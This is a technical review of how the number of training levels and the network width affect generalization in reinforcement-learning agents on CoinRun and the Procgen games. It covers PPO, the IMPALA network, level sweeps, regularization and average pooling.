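# Training levels, network width and generalization in CoinRun and Procgen

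## How agents are trained and tested on generated game levels

CoinRun and the games in the Procgen Benchmark are simple video games whose levels are generated by a computer program in practically unlimited numbers. OpenAI released them in 2018 and 2019 so that researchers could train a game-playing agent on some levels and test it on others. Scores on the unseen levels rise when the agent trains on more levels and when its neural network is wider. A rising score may reflect more competent play, an aim that better matches what the game rewards, or both. CoinRun, for example, rewards the agent for collecting a coin, which is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent that heads for the coin therefore earns nearly the same reward as one that heads for the right-hand end.

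### Reward, policy and value

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each timestep the agent receives an observation, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward. In Procgen, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) describe in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, the observation is a 64×64-pixel colour image. The action is one of 15 button combinations, some of which do nothing in some games. One play of a level is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected, and less likely if it led to less.

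The part of the agent that chooses actions is the policy, or actor. Given a picture, it assigns a probability to each of the 15 actions, and the agent draws one of them at random according to those probabilities. A second part, the value function or critic, estimates from the same picture how much reward is still to come. Reward counts for less the further off it is, because every step of delay multiplies it by a discount factor, γ. In the notation of Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, the value of a state x under a policy π is

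V(x) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and E the average over the ways in which play under π may go on from x.

CoinRun and Procgen experiments normally set the discount factor γ to 0.999. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, chose this value for CoinRun because even an optimal player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. In Procgen's version of the game, the coin is worth 10 points when collected. At the start of a 500-step level, its discounted value is about 6.1 points with γ = 0.999 but less than 0.1 with γ = 0.99. The value of a game image also depends on how good the policy is. If the agent reaches a coin 100 steps ahead 80% of the time, the value is 0.8 × 10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 7.2, and it rises as the agent gets better at surviving.

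The usual training algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between playing and updating. In Procgen's hard setting, 256 copies of the game run in parallel and the current policy plays 256 steps in each, which gives a batch of 65,536 steps. For each step the algorithm then estimates an advantage, meaning how much better things went than the value function had predicted. The advantage is built from one-step errors of the form

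δ = reward + γ × V(next state) − V(present state).

Suppose the agent jumps over a saw and the value estimate rises from 6.0 to 7.5. The agent hasn't received a reward yet, but δ is about +1.5, so training makes the jump more probable in that situation. If the agent had hit the saw, the episode would have ended with no further reward, and δ would have been −6.0. PPO adds up these errors over the current and later steps, multiplying the weight by 0.95γ at each step. The coin may be hundreds of steps away, so it influences moves early in a level mostly through the value function.

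Large updates can wreck a policy, so PPO limits them. Write ρ for the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and A for its advantage. PPO maximizes the average over the batch of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A),

where "clip" holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. If an action had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, raising that probability beyond 0.12 brings no further gain. Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. The average score was 0.82 with it and −0.39 without it.

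The other two terms in the objective are a penalty on the squared error of the value function's predictions and a small bonus for spreading probability over several actions, so that the agent keeps exploring. PPO makes three passes over the batch and discards it, and the agent then plays again with the updated policy. A run of 200 million steps takes about 3,050 such rounds.

Reward affects the agent only through training updates. The standard Procgen agent has no memory and does not receive the reward as input, so once training stops, its policy is a fixed rule that turns the current image into action probabilities.

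### Convolutional networks and their width

That rule is a convolutional neural network. Its input is a picture stored as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the grids. Each filter has a 3 × 3 patch of weights for every incoming grid. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products. Each filter's sums form a new grid, called a channel, with high numbers wherever the picture matches the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge or a patch of gold. The next layer's filters slide across all of these channels, so later channels can mark more complex patterns, such as a whole coin or the edge of a chasm. Training sets all the weights, so no programmer chooses which pattern a channel will match.

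Most Procgen experiments use the IMPALA network, the larger of the two networks in Espeholt and colleagues' work. It is a residual network with 15 convolutional layers, in which some groups of layers add their output to their input instead of replacing it. This makes deep networks easier to train. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) lists the dimensions of the version common in Procgen work: three blocks with 16, 32 and 32 channels, each of which halves the side of the grid, from 64 down to 8. The result is 32 grids of 8 × 8, or 2,048 numbers. A final layer condenses them to 256, from which the policy and the value function each compute their output. This image encoder has about 622,000 weights. The original CoinRun experiments also used the Nature-CNN, a smaller network of three convolutional layers that came from earlier work on Atari games.

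Widening the network gives every convolutional layer more channels while the number of layers stays the same. The width factor multiplies the channel counts, so at a width factor of 4 the three blocks have 64, 128 and 128 channels. Doubling the width quadruples the weights in nearly every convolutional layer, because there are twice as many filters and each spans twice as many incoming channels. Cobbe and colleagues say in the Procgen paper that the size of the whole network grows with about the square of the width factor. The actual growth depends on the final layer. If its output stays at 256 numbers, its weights grow only in proportion to the width, and in the standard encoder that layer holds more than four fifths of all the weights.

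### The games

CoinRun is a platform game in which the character starts at the far left of a level and the coin lies at the far right. Between them are stationary saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms, all of which are fatal on contact. The only reward is for collecting the coin. An episode ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, OpenAI's announcement of the game, gives an average episode length of 100 steps. The level generator first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. The picture is centred on the character, so on a long level the coin comes into view only towards the end.

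Cobbe and colleagues wanted existing algorithms to come close to mastering CoinRun, given enough levels and training, so that failures on new levels would point to poor generalization rather than a game that was too hard. The Procgen version is harder than the original. It leaves out the two small squares that showed the character's velocity in a corner of the picture, and it is difficult to tell from a single frame whether the character is rising or falling.

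Procgen adds fifteen games to CoinRun, all with the same picture size and the same 15 actions. Jumper, Ninja and Climber are also platform games, in which the player looks for a carrot, a mushroom and stars, respectively. StarPilot, BossFight and Plunder are shooting games. In CaveFlyer the player steers a spaceship through caves, in Dodgeball the player throws balls at enemies in a walled room, and in Miner the player digs for diamonds while avoiding being crushed by boulders. Chaser resembles Pac-Man, and Leaper resembles Frogger. In FruitBot the player gains points for picking up fruit and loses points for picking up other objects, and in BigFish a small fish grows by eating smaller ones. The generator varies the layout, the position and timing of objects, and usually the artwork.

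The remaining two games, Maze and Heist, are used in later experiments. In Maze, a mouse must find the only piece of cheese in a maze of between 3 × 3 and 25 × 25 cells. In Heist, the player must reach a gem behind coloured locks by collecting the matching key for each lock from somewhere in the maze. Collected keys appear in the top right corner of the screen. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) ranks these two as the hardest games in the suite for generalization.

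### Training levels and test levels

A level is one game layout, generated from a number called a seed. The same seed always produces the same level. The generator's rules and probabilities define the level distribution. A researcher fixes the training set by choosing a starting seed and a number of levels. In OpenAI's published code for the Procgen experiments, requesting 500 levels gives the paper's training set, and changing the starting seed to 1,000 gives a different 500. Each training episode begins on a level drawn at random from the set.

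Test levels come from the same generator under the same settings and differ from the training levels only in their seeds. In CoinRun and Procgen, the agent plays them with its weights frozen, whereas an earlier benchmark built on *Sonic the Hedgehog* allowed a million steps of further learning on the test levels. Cobbe and colleagues averaged each CoinRun result over 10,000 test episodes and repeated the whole experiment five times with new training sets. Because there are about 4.3 billion (2³²) possible seeds, a test episode almost never uses a training level.

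The generalization gap is the score on training levels minus the score on unseen levels from the same distribution. An agent that had only memorized a separate route through each training level would have a very large gap. The CoinRun agents had ample opportunity to memorize levels, since they trained for 256 million steps. At 100 steps per episode, that is about 2.5 million episodes, or about 5,000 plays of each level in a set of 500.

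For Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues recommend 500 training levels and 200 million steps on the hard setting. They chose 500 because agents begin to generalize near that number. A hard run took about 24 GPU-hours per game, so they also provided an easy setting, with 200 levels and 25 million steps, that takes about three. "Hard" and "easy" describe distributions of levels, and each contains levels of very different difficulty. Papers still use these level counts. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) uses 500 hard levels and calls that standard protocol, while *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses 200 easy levels.

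### Reading the scores

The games pay on different scales. A perfect score in CoinRun is 10, while a very strong StarPilot agent earns about 64 on the easy setting. To average across games, Cobbe and colleagues convert each mean return R into a normalized return:

(R − Rmin) / (Rmax − Rmin).

Rmax is the highest achievable return or an estimate of it. In eleven games it follows from the rules. In three others it is the most a player could earn on a level, averaged over many generated levels, and in StarPilot and FruitBot it is the score of a PPO agent after 8 billion steps. Rmin is the score of a policy trained with its observations masked out. A normalized return of 0 therefore means the agent does no better than one that sees nothing, and 1 means its play is roughly perfect.

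In CoinRun, the blind agent's score, Rmin, is 5 on both settings. The only reward is 10 points for the coin, so this agent collected it on about half of all levels. An agent with no memory and an input that never changes can learn only one fixed mixture of actions to use throughout every level, here presumably running right and jumping. With a minimum of 5 and a maximum of 10, a raw score of 8 is a normalized return of 0.6.

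Five other games also pay a single reward at the end, and for them too Rmin translates directly into a share of levels.

| Game | Levels a blind agent completes, hard | Levels a blind agent completes, easy |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 50% | 50% |
| Maze | 40% | 50% |
| Heist | 20% | 35% |
| Ninja | 20% | 35% |
| Leaper | 15% | 30% |
| Jumper | 10% | 30% |

Pressing buttons at random is a weaker baseline in CoinRun than the blind agent because random play doesn't favor moving right. Keshari measured random play at 3.28 on unseen easy levels, well below the blind agent's 5.

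Test scores also depend on how the agent picks its actions. Keshari trained CoinRun agents for only 8 million steps, a third of the usual easy budget, and scored them twice on the same unseen levels. When the agents sampled actions from the policy's probabilities, as in training, they averaged 5.72. When they always took the most probable action, they averaged 3.57, which is hard to distinguish from random play. Keshari suggests that an agent whose policy doesn't strongly favor any action may repeat a failing move forever if it always takes the most probable one, while random sampling would eventually get the character past the obstacle. Of twelve public Procgen codebases in the same study, eleven test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample actions when testing PPO-type agents. Published Procgen scores for these agents therefore mostly reflect sampled actions.

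A generalization gap is hard to interpret without a baseline such as random play. After 25 million steps on Heist's easy setting, Keshari's agents scored 6.94 on their 200 training levels and 3.00 on unseen levels. Random play scored 3.15 on the same unseen levels.

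## More training levels: from memorized routes to general play

A gap like the one in Heist usually shrinks when agents train on more levels. In the CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of levels and measured how often each collected the coin on levels it had never played.

### The CoinRun sweep

Eight agents trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. A ninth had an unlimited supply, so it played a new level in nearly every episode, about 2 million in all. Each agent played for 256 million steps. Cobbe and colleagues ran this experiment with both the Nature-CNN and the IMPALA network. The scores below are percentages of levels completed, averaged over five runs.

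| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, test | Gap | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 32.66 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 32.81 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 27.31 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.91 |
| 1,000 | 95.70 | 72.51 | 23.19 | 97.71 | 84.84 | 12.87 |
| 2,000 | 92.65 | 75.60 | 17.05 | 97.82 | 90.92 | 6.90 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 11.83 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 1.83 |
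| 8,000 | 88.94 | 84.02 | 4.92 | 98.13 | 97.29 | 0.84 |
| 12,000 | 89.11 | 86.41 | 2.70 | 98.14 | 97.51 | 0.63 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 1.66 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.27 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 0.83 | 98.11 | 98.29 | −0.18 |

With the IMPALA network, the agent fails 33% of unseen levels after training on 100 levels, 4% after 4,000 and 2% after 16,000. The training score hardly changes, so the gap between training and test scores closes because the agent gets better at new levels. The 67% success rate at 100 levels overstates the agent's skill, because in Procgen's version of CoinRun an agent that sees nothing still collects the coin on half of all levels. If the same holds for the original game, the agents trained on 100 levels were only about a third of the way from blind play to perfect play.

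The Nature-CNN's gap also nearly closes, but the causes differ in proportion. Between 100 and 16,000 levels, the gap shrinks by 31 points, 21 from better play on unseen levels and 10 from worse play on training levels. A network can therefore have a small gap and still play at a mediocre level. The Nature-CNN trained on 16,000 levels has almost the same gap as the IMPALA network trained on 4,000, but its test score is 88%, compared with 96% for IMPALA.

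The IMPALA network gains more from additional training levels than the Nature-CNN does. Trained on only 100 levels, the two do equally well on unseen ones. At 500 levels the IMPALA network is 10 points ahead, and at 2,000 it beats a Nature-CNN trained on unlimited levels.

### Harder games need more levels

Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other games. In RandomMazes, the agent searches for the exit of a maze of up to 25 × 25 cells and sees only the 9 × 9 patch around it. In CoinRun-Platforms, several coins are scattered across a larger level with moving monsters. The agent earns 1 point per coin and 9 more for collecting them all. Both games require the agent to remember where it has been, so the researchers added a long short-term memory (LSTM), a network component that carries information from one step to the next.

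In RandomMazes, agents trained on 1,000 levels solved 92% of those levels and 68% of new ones. The gap was 12 points at 16,000 training levels and 6 points at 32,000, and it didn't fall below 1 point until 64,000. In CoinRun, it was already below 1 point at 8,000. The mazes look much plainer than CoinRun levels, so rich graphics can't explain the larger requirement. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that learning to use memory makes generalization harder.

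CoinRun-Platforms needed 2 billion steps of training. With 100 levels, agents averaged 14.0 points on the training levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 6,400 levels, they averaged 11.7 and 11.4. Both scores kept rising as the training set grew further, to about 15.2 with 409,600 levels and 15.9 with an unlimited supply. More training levels can improve an agent even after it does about equally well on new and familiar levels.

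For the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues ran a similar sweep on all sixteen games, with sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, 200 million steps and four runs per setting. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. In some games the gap at 500 levels was small only because the agent played badly on both.

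The number of training levels needed depends on how much the levels vary. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) compares Procgen with MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. In MiniGrid, agents trained on about 1,000 levels scored similarly on training and test levels, while in Procgen this took more than 10,000.

### How an agent memorizes levels, and why it stops

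An agent can memorize a level because the same sequence of actions has the same result on every attempt. The standard CoinRun agent has no memory, so it can't store a route as a list of button presses. But it can learn which action to take on each picture, which amounts to storing a route as long as the pictures differ from level to level.

When there are few levels, each usually has its own combination of visual themes. *Network Randomization* (2019) counts 34 themes for CoinRun's backgrounds, 6 for the ground, 5 for the character and 9 for obstacles, which makes 9,180 combinations. If the generator chose each theme independently and with equal probability, the expected number of pairs with identical themes in a set of 100 levels would be about one half, so nearly every level would look different from the rest.

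Suppose that on one level a saw stands just ahead, the background is a desert, and jumping is the right move. PPO changes the weights to make jumping more probable on this image, which it can do by strengthening the network's response to the saw, the desert, or the two together. All three work equally well on this level. But on a new level with a desert background and no saw at that spot, a response to the desert leads to a pointless or fatal jump.

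With 100 training levels, each background appears on about three, so training rarely corrects an agent that responds to the background. With 16,000 levels, each background appears on about 470, and the obstacles are in different places on each. Some updates then make the agent more likely to jump when it sees a desert and others make it less likely, so they largely cancel out. Updates consistently make the agent more likely to jump at saws, because jumping over a saw helps whatever the background is.

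Memorizing also gets harder with more levels. In 256 million steps, an agent plays each of 100 levels at least 20,000 times, but each of 16,000 levels only about 125 times or slightly more. To memorize all 16,000, it would have to store 160 times as many routes with far less practice on each.

Training on more levels breaks an association between two things only if they vary independently, as backgrounds and obstacles do. But the coin is at the right-hand end of every CoinRun level, so adding more ordinary levels won't break an association between moving right and being rewarded.

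Experiments with other games also found memorization. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on a single level of a Zelda-like game scored close to the maximum on that level and often below random play on others. Training on four levels raised test scores only slightly. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tests for memorization by replacing part of the reward with random numbers, which no general rule can predict. On a simulated throwing task, agents could still memorize the training set perfectly while failing on the test set. In another setting, the network was too small to memorize the random rewards of 100 seeds, so it learned the true reward until random numbers had replaced it completely.

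The Procgen paper also describes an experiment with levels in a fixed order. Every episode started on the same first level, and the agent moved on to the next level each time it completed one, until it failed. This resembles the usual way of training on Atari games. The supply of levels was unlimited in principle, but agents rarely got past the twentieth. They became competent on the first several levels of most games. When Cobbe and colleagues then tested them on levels drawn at random, the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to the game in general. Generalization therefore depends on how many levels the agent actually practices on, and the fixed order gave agents far more practice on the early levels than on later ones.

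### A bound on the generalization gap

Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give a mathematical account of learning from a finite number of levels. They treat a level as a fixed function from sequences of actions to what the agent sees and earns. A policy has one average value on the n training levels and another on all the levels that the generator can produce. The expected difference between them satisfies

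average gap ≤ √( (2C² / n) × MI ).

C is the width of the range of possible values, which is 10 if a level is worth between 0 and 10 points. MI is the mutual information between the training set and the learned policy. It measures how much someone could learn from the policy about which levels were in the training set. If the agent would have learned the same policy from any set of training levels, MI is 0 and so is the expected gap.

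With C = 10, the bound guarantees an average gap of at most 1 point only if MI is at most n/200. That limit is 2.5 nats for 500 levels and 80 nats for 16,000 (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). Identifying a particular set of 500 seeds from 4.3 billion takes about 8,500 nats. If the whole training set could be identified from the policy, the bound would be 58 points, which guarantees nothing on a 10-point scale.

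More levels lower the bound only if MI grows more slowly than n. If a network memorized each new level as thoroughly as the last, MI would rise in proportion to n and the bound would not fall. The formula therefore supports the competing-updates explanation, that more levels help when they lead the network to keep less information about each one. It can't predict the numbers in the CoinRun table, because MI is very hard to measure in a network with hundreds of thousands of weights.

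Bertran and colleagues also prove that the best general policy can do worse on the training levels than a policy that exploits knowledge of those levels. They compare the second policy to a speed-runner who knows a level by heart and takes a running jump without being able to see the landing place, where a player who doesn't know the level would have to be more careful.

In CoinRun, an agent trained on 500 levels averaged 9.74 points on those levels, while an agent trained on unlimited levels averaged 9.14 on the same 500. On new levels, the first agent averaged 7.47 and the second 9.05. On the training levels that both completed, the agent trained on unlimited levels took 4.65 more steps on average, though the difference varied greatly between levels. Episodes averaged 45 to 50 steps, counting both successes and failures, so the difference was close to a tenth of an average episode.

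### Why training scores can rise with more levels

In supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers, a larger training set usually lowers the training score because there is more to fit. The Nature-CNN's training score in CoinRun mostly follows this pattern. But in CoinRun-Platforms, the training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. In RandomMazes, it rose from 92% with 1,000 levels to 99% with 16,000. In many Procgen games, the training score also rises once the training set passes a certain size.

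Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an "implicit curriculum" in the generated levels. A reinforcement-learning agent must find a reward before it can learn from it. On a short CoinRun level with few obstacles, near-random play sometimes reaches the coin, and the agent learns to jump over a saw there. If that skill works on other levels, the agent gets further on a longer level where it had never earned a reward. It then learns the next skill from the reward it finds. A large training set has many levels of intermediate difficulty and favors skills that carry over. An agent that memorizes easy levels one by one learns little that helps it on a hard one.

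The low point in CoinRun-Platforms fits this account. An agent can memorize much of a set of 100 levels, but 1,600 levels are too many to memorize well and perhaps too few for it to learn skills that work on all of them.

Removing the curriculum can prevent learning. Cobbe and colleagues picked one difficult level from each of eight Procgen games, including CoinRun, Maze and Heist, on which random play almost never finds a reward. PPO scored 0 after 200 million steps on these levels, although it makes progress on the same games when it trains on many levels. Because the single levels were chosen for their difficulty, this comparison changes both the number of levels and how hard they are. It supports the idea that training on many levels helps the agent find rewards, but it doesn't establish how much of the rise in training scores the curriculum causes.

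### Training time and the amount of data

All agents in a sweep play for the same number of steps, so those with more levels get less practice on each. This can make large training sets look less useful than they are. In CoinRun-Platforms, the scores for the largest training sets partly reflect how fast agents learn. The agent with unlimited levels had reached 16 points after 2 billion steps, but it needed about 6 billion to level off at 20.

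With small training sets, the opposite concern is that too much practice on a few levels may have harmed the agent. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, trained PPO agents on only 50 levels of Maze. The agents' scores on unseen mazes fell during training and ended below the score of the random policy they started with. Stopping earlier would have given a better test score, so a sweep that trains every agent for the same number of steps may overstate how poorly agents must perform when trained on few levels.

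More training on the same levels doesn't always do harm. In Heist, Keshari's agents scored higher on their training levels after 25 million steps than after 8 million, but no higher on unseen levels. The longer runs also used 256 parallel games instead of 16, so the comparison isn't exact.

Offline learning, in which an agent learns from recordings of another agent's play instead of playing during training, offers a way to separate the effect of more levels from the effect of more play. Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made such recordings for all sixteen Procgen games. They varied the number of levels in the recordings from 200 to 100,000 and, in a separate experiment, the amount of recorded play. Recordings from more levels significantly improved scores on unseen levels, while more recorded play alone did not. This held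 for every offline method they tried, including behavioral cloning, which trains a network to copy the recorded actions. The learner doesn't explore in these experiments, so more levels are unlikely to help only by making rewards easier to find.

### Better scores from the same levels

Regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, can also raise test scores without changing the training set. Cobbe and colleagues tested several regularization methods on IMPALA agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels. L2 regularization penalizes large weights, and dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training. Data augmentation covered random rectangles of the picture with random colours, and batch normalization rescales the numbers inside the network using averages over a batch of pictures. Each method improved generalization, though dropout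 helped less than L2. Combining L2, augmentation and batch normalization was only slightly better than using the best of the three alone, which suggests that they address much the same problem.

Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than any of these. Cobbe and colleagues either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or gave PPO a larger bonus for spreading probability over several actions. The two methods had similar effects, but learning was slower, so these runs lasted 512 million steps instead of 256 million. An agent whose moves sometimes go wrong can't rely on an exact memorized route because it keeps ending up off the route.

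Bertran and colleagues report results for several methods on 500 CoinRun levels, all using agents with batch normalization and an LSTM. Their own method divides the training levels into ten subsets and trains a separate policy for each on top of a shared image encoder. The agent always acts on the average of the ten policies, so a move that works only on a few memorized levels gets little weight in that average.

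| Method | Score on training levels | Score on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| 500 levels, batch normalization only | 9.74 | 7.47 |
| With L2 | 9.56 | 7.49 |
| With L2 and data augmentation | 9.36 | 7.99 |
| Average of ten policies, with L2 | 9.54 | 8.23 |
| Unlimited levels, with L2 | 9.14 | 9.05 |

L2 alone made almost no difference, perhaps because the penalty was five times weaker than the best one in the CoinRun paper. Adding augmentation closed about a third of the gap to the agent trained on unlimited levels, and averaging ten policies closed about half. As a rough comparison, L2 and augmentation together raised the share of levels completed by 5 points, about as much as the IMPALA agents in Cobbe and colleagues' sweep gained when their training set grew from 500 to 1,000 levels.

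Besides disrupting memorized routes, randomness can help an agent handle uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues point out that an agent with limited training is uncertain about new levels even when the picture contains everything it needs to know. In their example, an agent keeps guessing what object is in an image until it is right, with a penalty for each error. Suppose its training leaves a 64% chance that the object is a shirt and a 36% chance that it is a coat. An agent that always guesses "shirt" will be wrong forever in 36% of cases. The best policy without memory picks each answer with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right, here 4/7 for "shirt" and 3/7 for "coat", and needs just under two guesses on average.

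On the training images, where the agent knows the answers, it does best by giving the same answer every time it sees a given image, so training favors a habit that works badly on new images. An ideal maze player would move decisively in mazes like those it knows and explore more randomly in unfamiliar ones. A general bonus for randomness applies to both kinds of maze, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that such methods can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy. Their method trains four policies on overlapping parts of the training set and penalizes disagreement between them. With 200 training levels, it beat PPO on unseen levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it on BigFish.

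Newer work also improves generalization without adding training levels. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent as usual and then train several new networks to copy its actions. The average of these copies can do significantly better in new situations than the original agent, especially if the copies learn from a wide range of positions within the training levels. The test score therefore depends on which positions the agent meets within the levels and how the network learns from them, as well as on the number of levels.

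### Later measurements

Later Procgen papers mostly use the recommended 200 or 500 levels instead of varying the number, partly because varying it takes so much compute. At about 24 GPU-hours per run, four runs of each of the sixteen games take more than 1,500 GPU-hours for each number of levels tested. Cobbe and colleagues considered the full sweep too computationally demanding to repeat regularly.

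Researchers have measured similar curves for language models trained by reinforcement learning in generated environments. *Agent-World* (2026) trains models to use software tools in up to 1,978 environments. The average score on four outside tests rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all 1,978, with smaller gains beyond 500. *RLVE* (2025) reports that training on more environments improved four language models on 50 held-out environments, and that more data from a single environment was not enough. The environments in these studies differ from one another more than CoinRun levels do. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding tasks under one set of rules from adding environments with new rules. Adding CoinRun levels only adds tasks under the same rules, while Agent-World also adds new tools and databases.

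## Wider networks: what improves and how far width is the cause

In CoinRun, the IMPALA network beats the Nature-CNN on unseen levels when the training set has 500 or more levels. Size explains little of this difference, since the IMPALA network has about 622,000 trained parameters and the Nature-CNN about 600,000, according to *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019). To isolate the effect of size, researchers have to enlarge one design and change nothing else. Cobbe and colleagues came close to doing this in the Procgen paper.

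### Widening the IMPALA network in Procgen

Cobbe and colleagues multiplied the channels in every convolutional layer of the IMPALA network by 1, 2 or 4 and trained each version three times per game. They also trained the Nature-CNN. Some agents trained on unlimited levels, to measure how quickly each network learns a game. Others trained on 500 levels and then played unseen ones, to measure generalization.

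The wider networks learned significantly faster on unlimited levels and, after training on 500 levels, scored significantly higher on unseen ones. The improvement was fairly consistent, though larger in some games than in others. The Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train, despite having nearly as many parameters as the narrowest IMPALA network. Cobbe and colleagues published these results as curves, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

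Cobbe and colleagues changed the learning rate along with the width. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was 0.0005 for the narrowest network, and they divided it by the square root of the width factor. That gives about 0.00035 at width 2 and 0.00025 at width 4. They lowered it because a channel in a wider layer adds up more inputs, so its weights must start out smaller to keep the sum at the same scale. With an unchanged learning rate, each update would change these smaller weights by a larger proportion.

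The adjustment makes the comparison fairer, but the experiment has no narrow network trained at the lower learning rate, so it can't show whether part of the gain came from smaller updates. Cobbe and colleagues also tried different batch sizes and numbers of passes over each batch, and found no further obvious gains.

### How many parameters width adds

The linear layer after the convolutions grows only in proportion to the width, so the whole network grows much more slowly than the square of the width factor. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) counts 626,256 parameters for the whole agent at width 1 and 1,441,680 at width 2. The same layer-by-layer count gives the figures for widths 3 and 4.

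| Width factor | Convolutional layers | Linear layer | Whole agent | Linear layer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97,600 | 524,544 | 626,256 | 83.76% |
| 2 | 388,736 | 1,048,832 | 1,441,680 | 72.75% |
| 3 | 873,408 | 1,573,120 | 2,450,640 | 64.19% |
| 4 | 1,551,616 | 2,097,408 | 3,653,136 | 57.41% |

Quadrupling the width multiplies the number of parameters by 5.8 rather than 16, because the linear layer still has 256 outputs.

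Widening the network increases computation faster than the parameter count. The network applies each convolutional filter at every position in the picture but uses each weight of the linear layer only once per picture. At width 2, the linear layer holds almost three quarters of the parameters but accounts for less than 1% of the 118 million multiplications. Doubling the width therefore roughly quadruples the computation, while the parameter count only slightly more than doubles.

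### A deeper and wider network in CoinRun

In the earlier CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues tried several larger versions of the IMPALA network and reported one, IMPALA-Large, which has five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many channels in each layer. It did better than the standard network whether trained on 500 levels or an unlimited number. Even larger networks gave diminishing returns, and training time rose steeply.

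The networks in this comparison differ in depth and in the size of the linear layer, as well as in width. Each block halves the side of the grid, so five blocks shrink it from 64 to 2, while the standard network's three shrink it to 8. If the two extra blocks have 64 channels each, the convolutional layers hold about 758,000 parameters, nearly eight times as many as in the standard network. The linear layer holds about 66,000, an eighth as many as in the standard network. The total is about 824,000, close to the 823,000 that Song and colleagues give for IMPALA-Large.

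IMPALA-Large has only a third more parameters than the standard network, but its parameters are distributed differently. Its better scores could come from more channels, more layers or the smaller linear layer. Later experiments varied the linear layer alone.

### Flattening and average pooling

The standard IMPALA network flattens its final grids, joining all their numbers into one list for the linear layer. That layer has separate weights for every position in the grid. If one channel marks enemies, for example, the layer receives 64 numbers from that channel, one per position, and has to learn separately what an enemy means at the top left and at the bottom right. With few training levels, enemies rarely appear at some positions, and the weights for those positions may fit incidental details of the levels where they did appear.

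Global average pooling replaces each channel's 64 numbers with their average, which roughly measures how much of the channel's pattern the picture contains. This is standard in image classification, and Trumpp and colleagues added it to the IMPALA network under the name Impoola. At width 2, it shrinks the linear layer from 1,048,832 parameters to 16,640 and the whole agent from 1,441,680 to 409,488. The convolutional layers and nearly all of the computation stay the same.

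Averaging can preserve information about where things are, which a player needs. Each grid position in the last convolutional layer draws on a region of up to 141 × 141 pixels, larger than the whole 64 × 64 picture. A channel can therefore mark a relation, such as an enemy just to the right of the character, and the policy can still detect from the channel's average that the relation holds somewhere. Convolutional layers can also pick up absolute positions from the blank border they add around the picture.

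Trumpp and colleagues tested pooled and flattened networks on all sixteen games with PPO, using 200 easy training levels and five runs per game. Their largest pooled network scored 17% higher on unseen levels than their largest flattened one, with 35% fewer parameters. The pooled network had width 4 and the flattened one width 3, so the 17% includes some effect of width.

The pooled network still performs better than the flattened network when both have the same width. At width 2, the flattened network came close on the easy training levels but fell further behind on unseen ones. On the hard setting, the pooled network did better on training levels as well. It also did better when both had unlimited levels, where extra capacity might be expected to help, so the million additional weights in the flattened network's linear layer evidently gave it no advantage.

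To test the effect of pooling, Trumpp and colleagues shifted all the fish in images from BigFish together by up to 8 pixels, leaving the background in place. The fish keep the same positions relative to one another, so the best action should stay much the same. The flattened network's action probabilities changed substantially, while the pooled network's changed much less.

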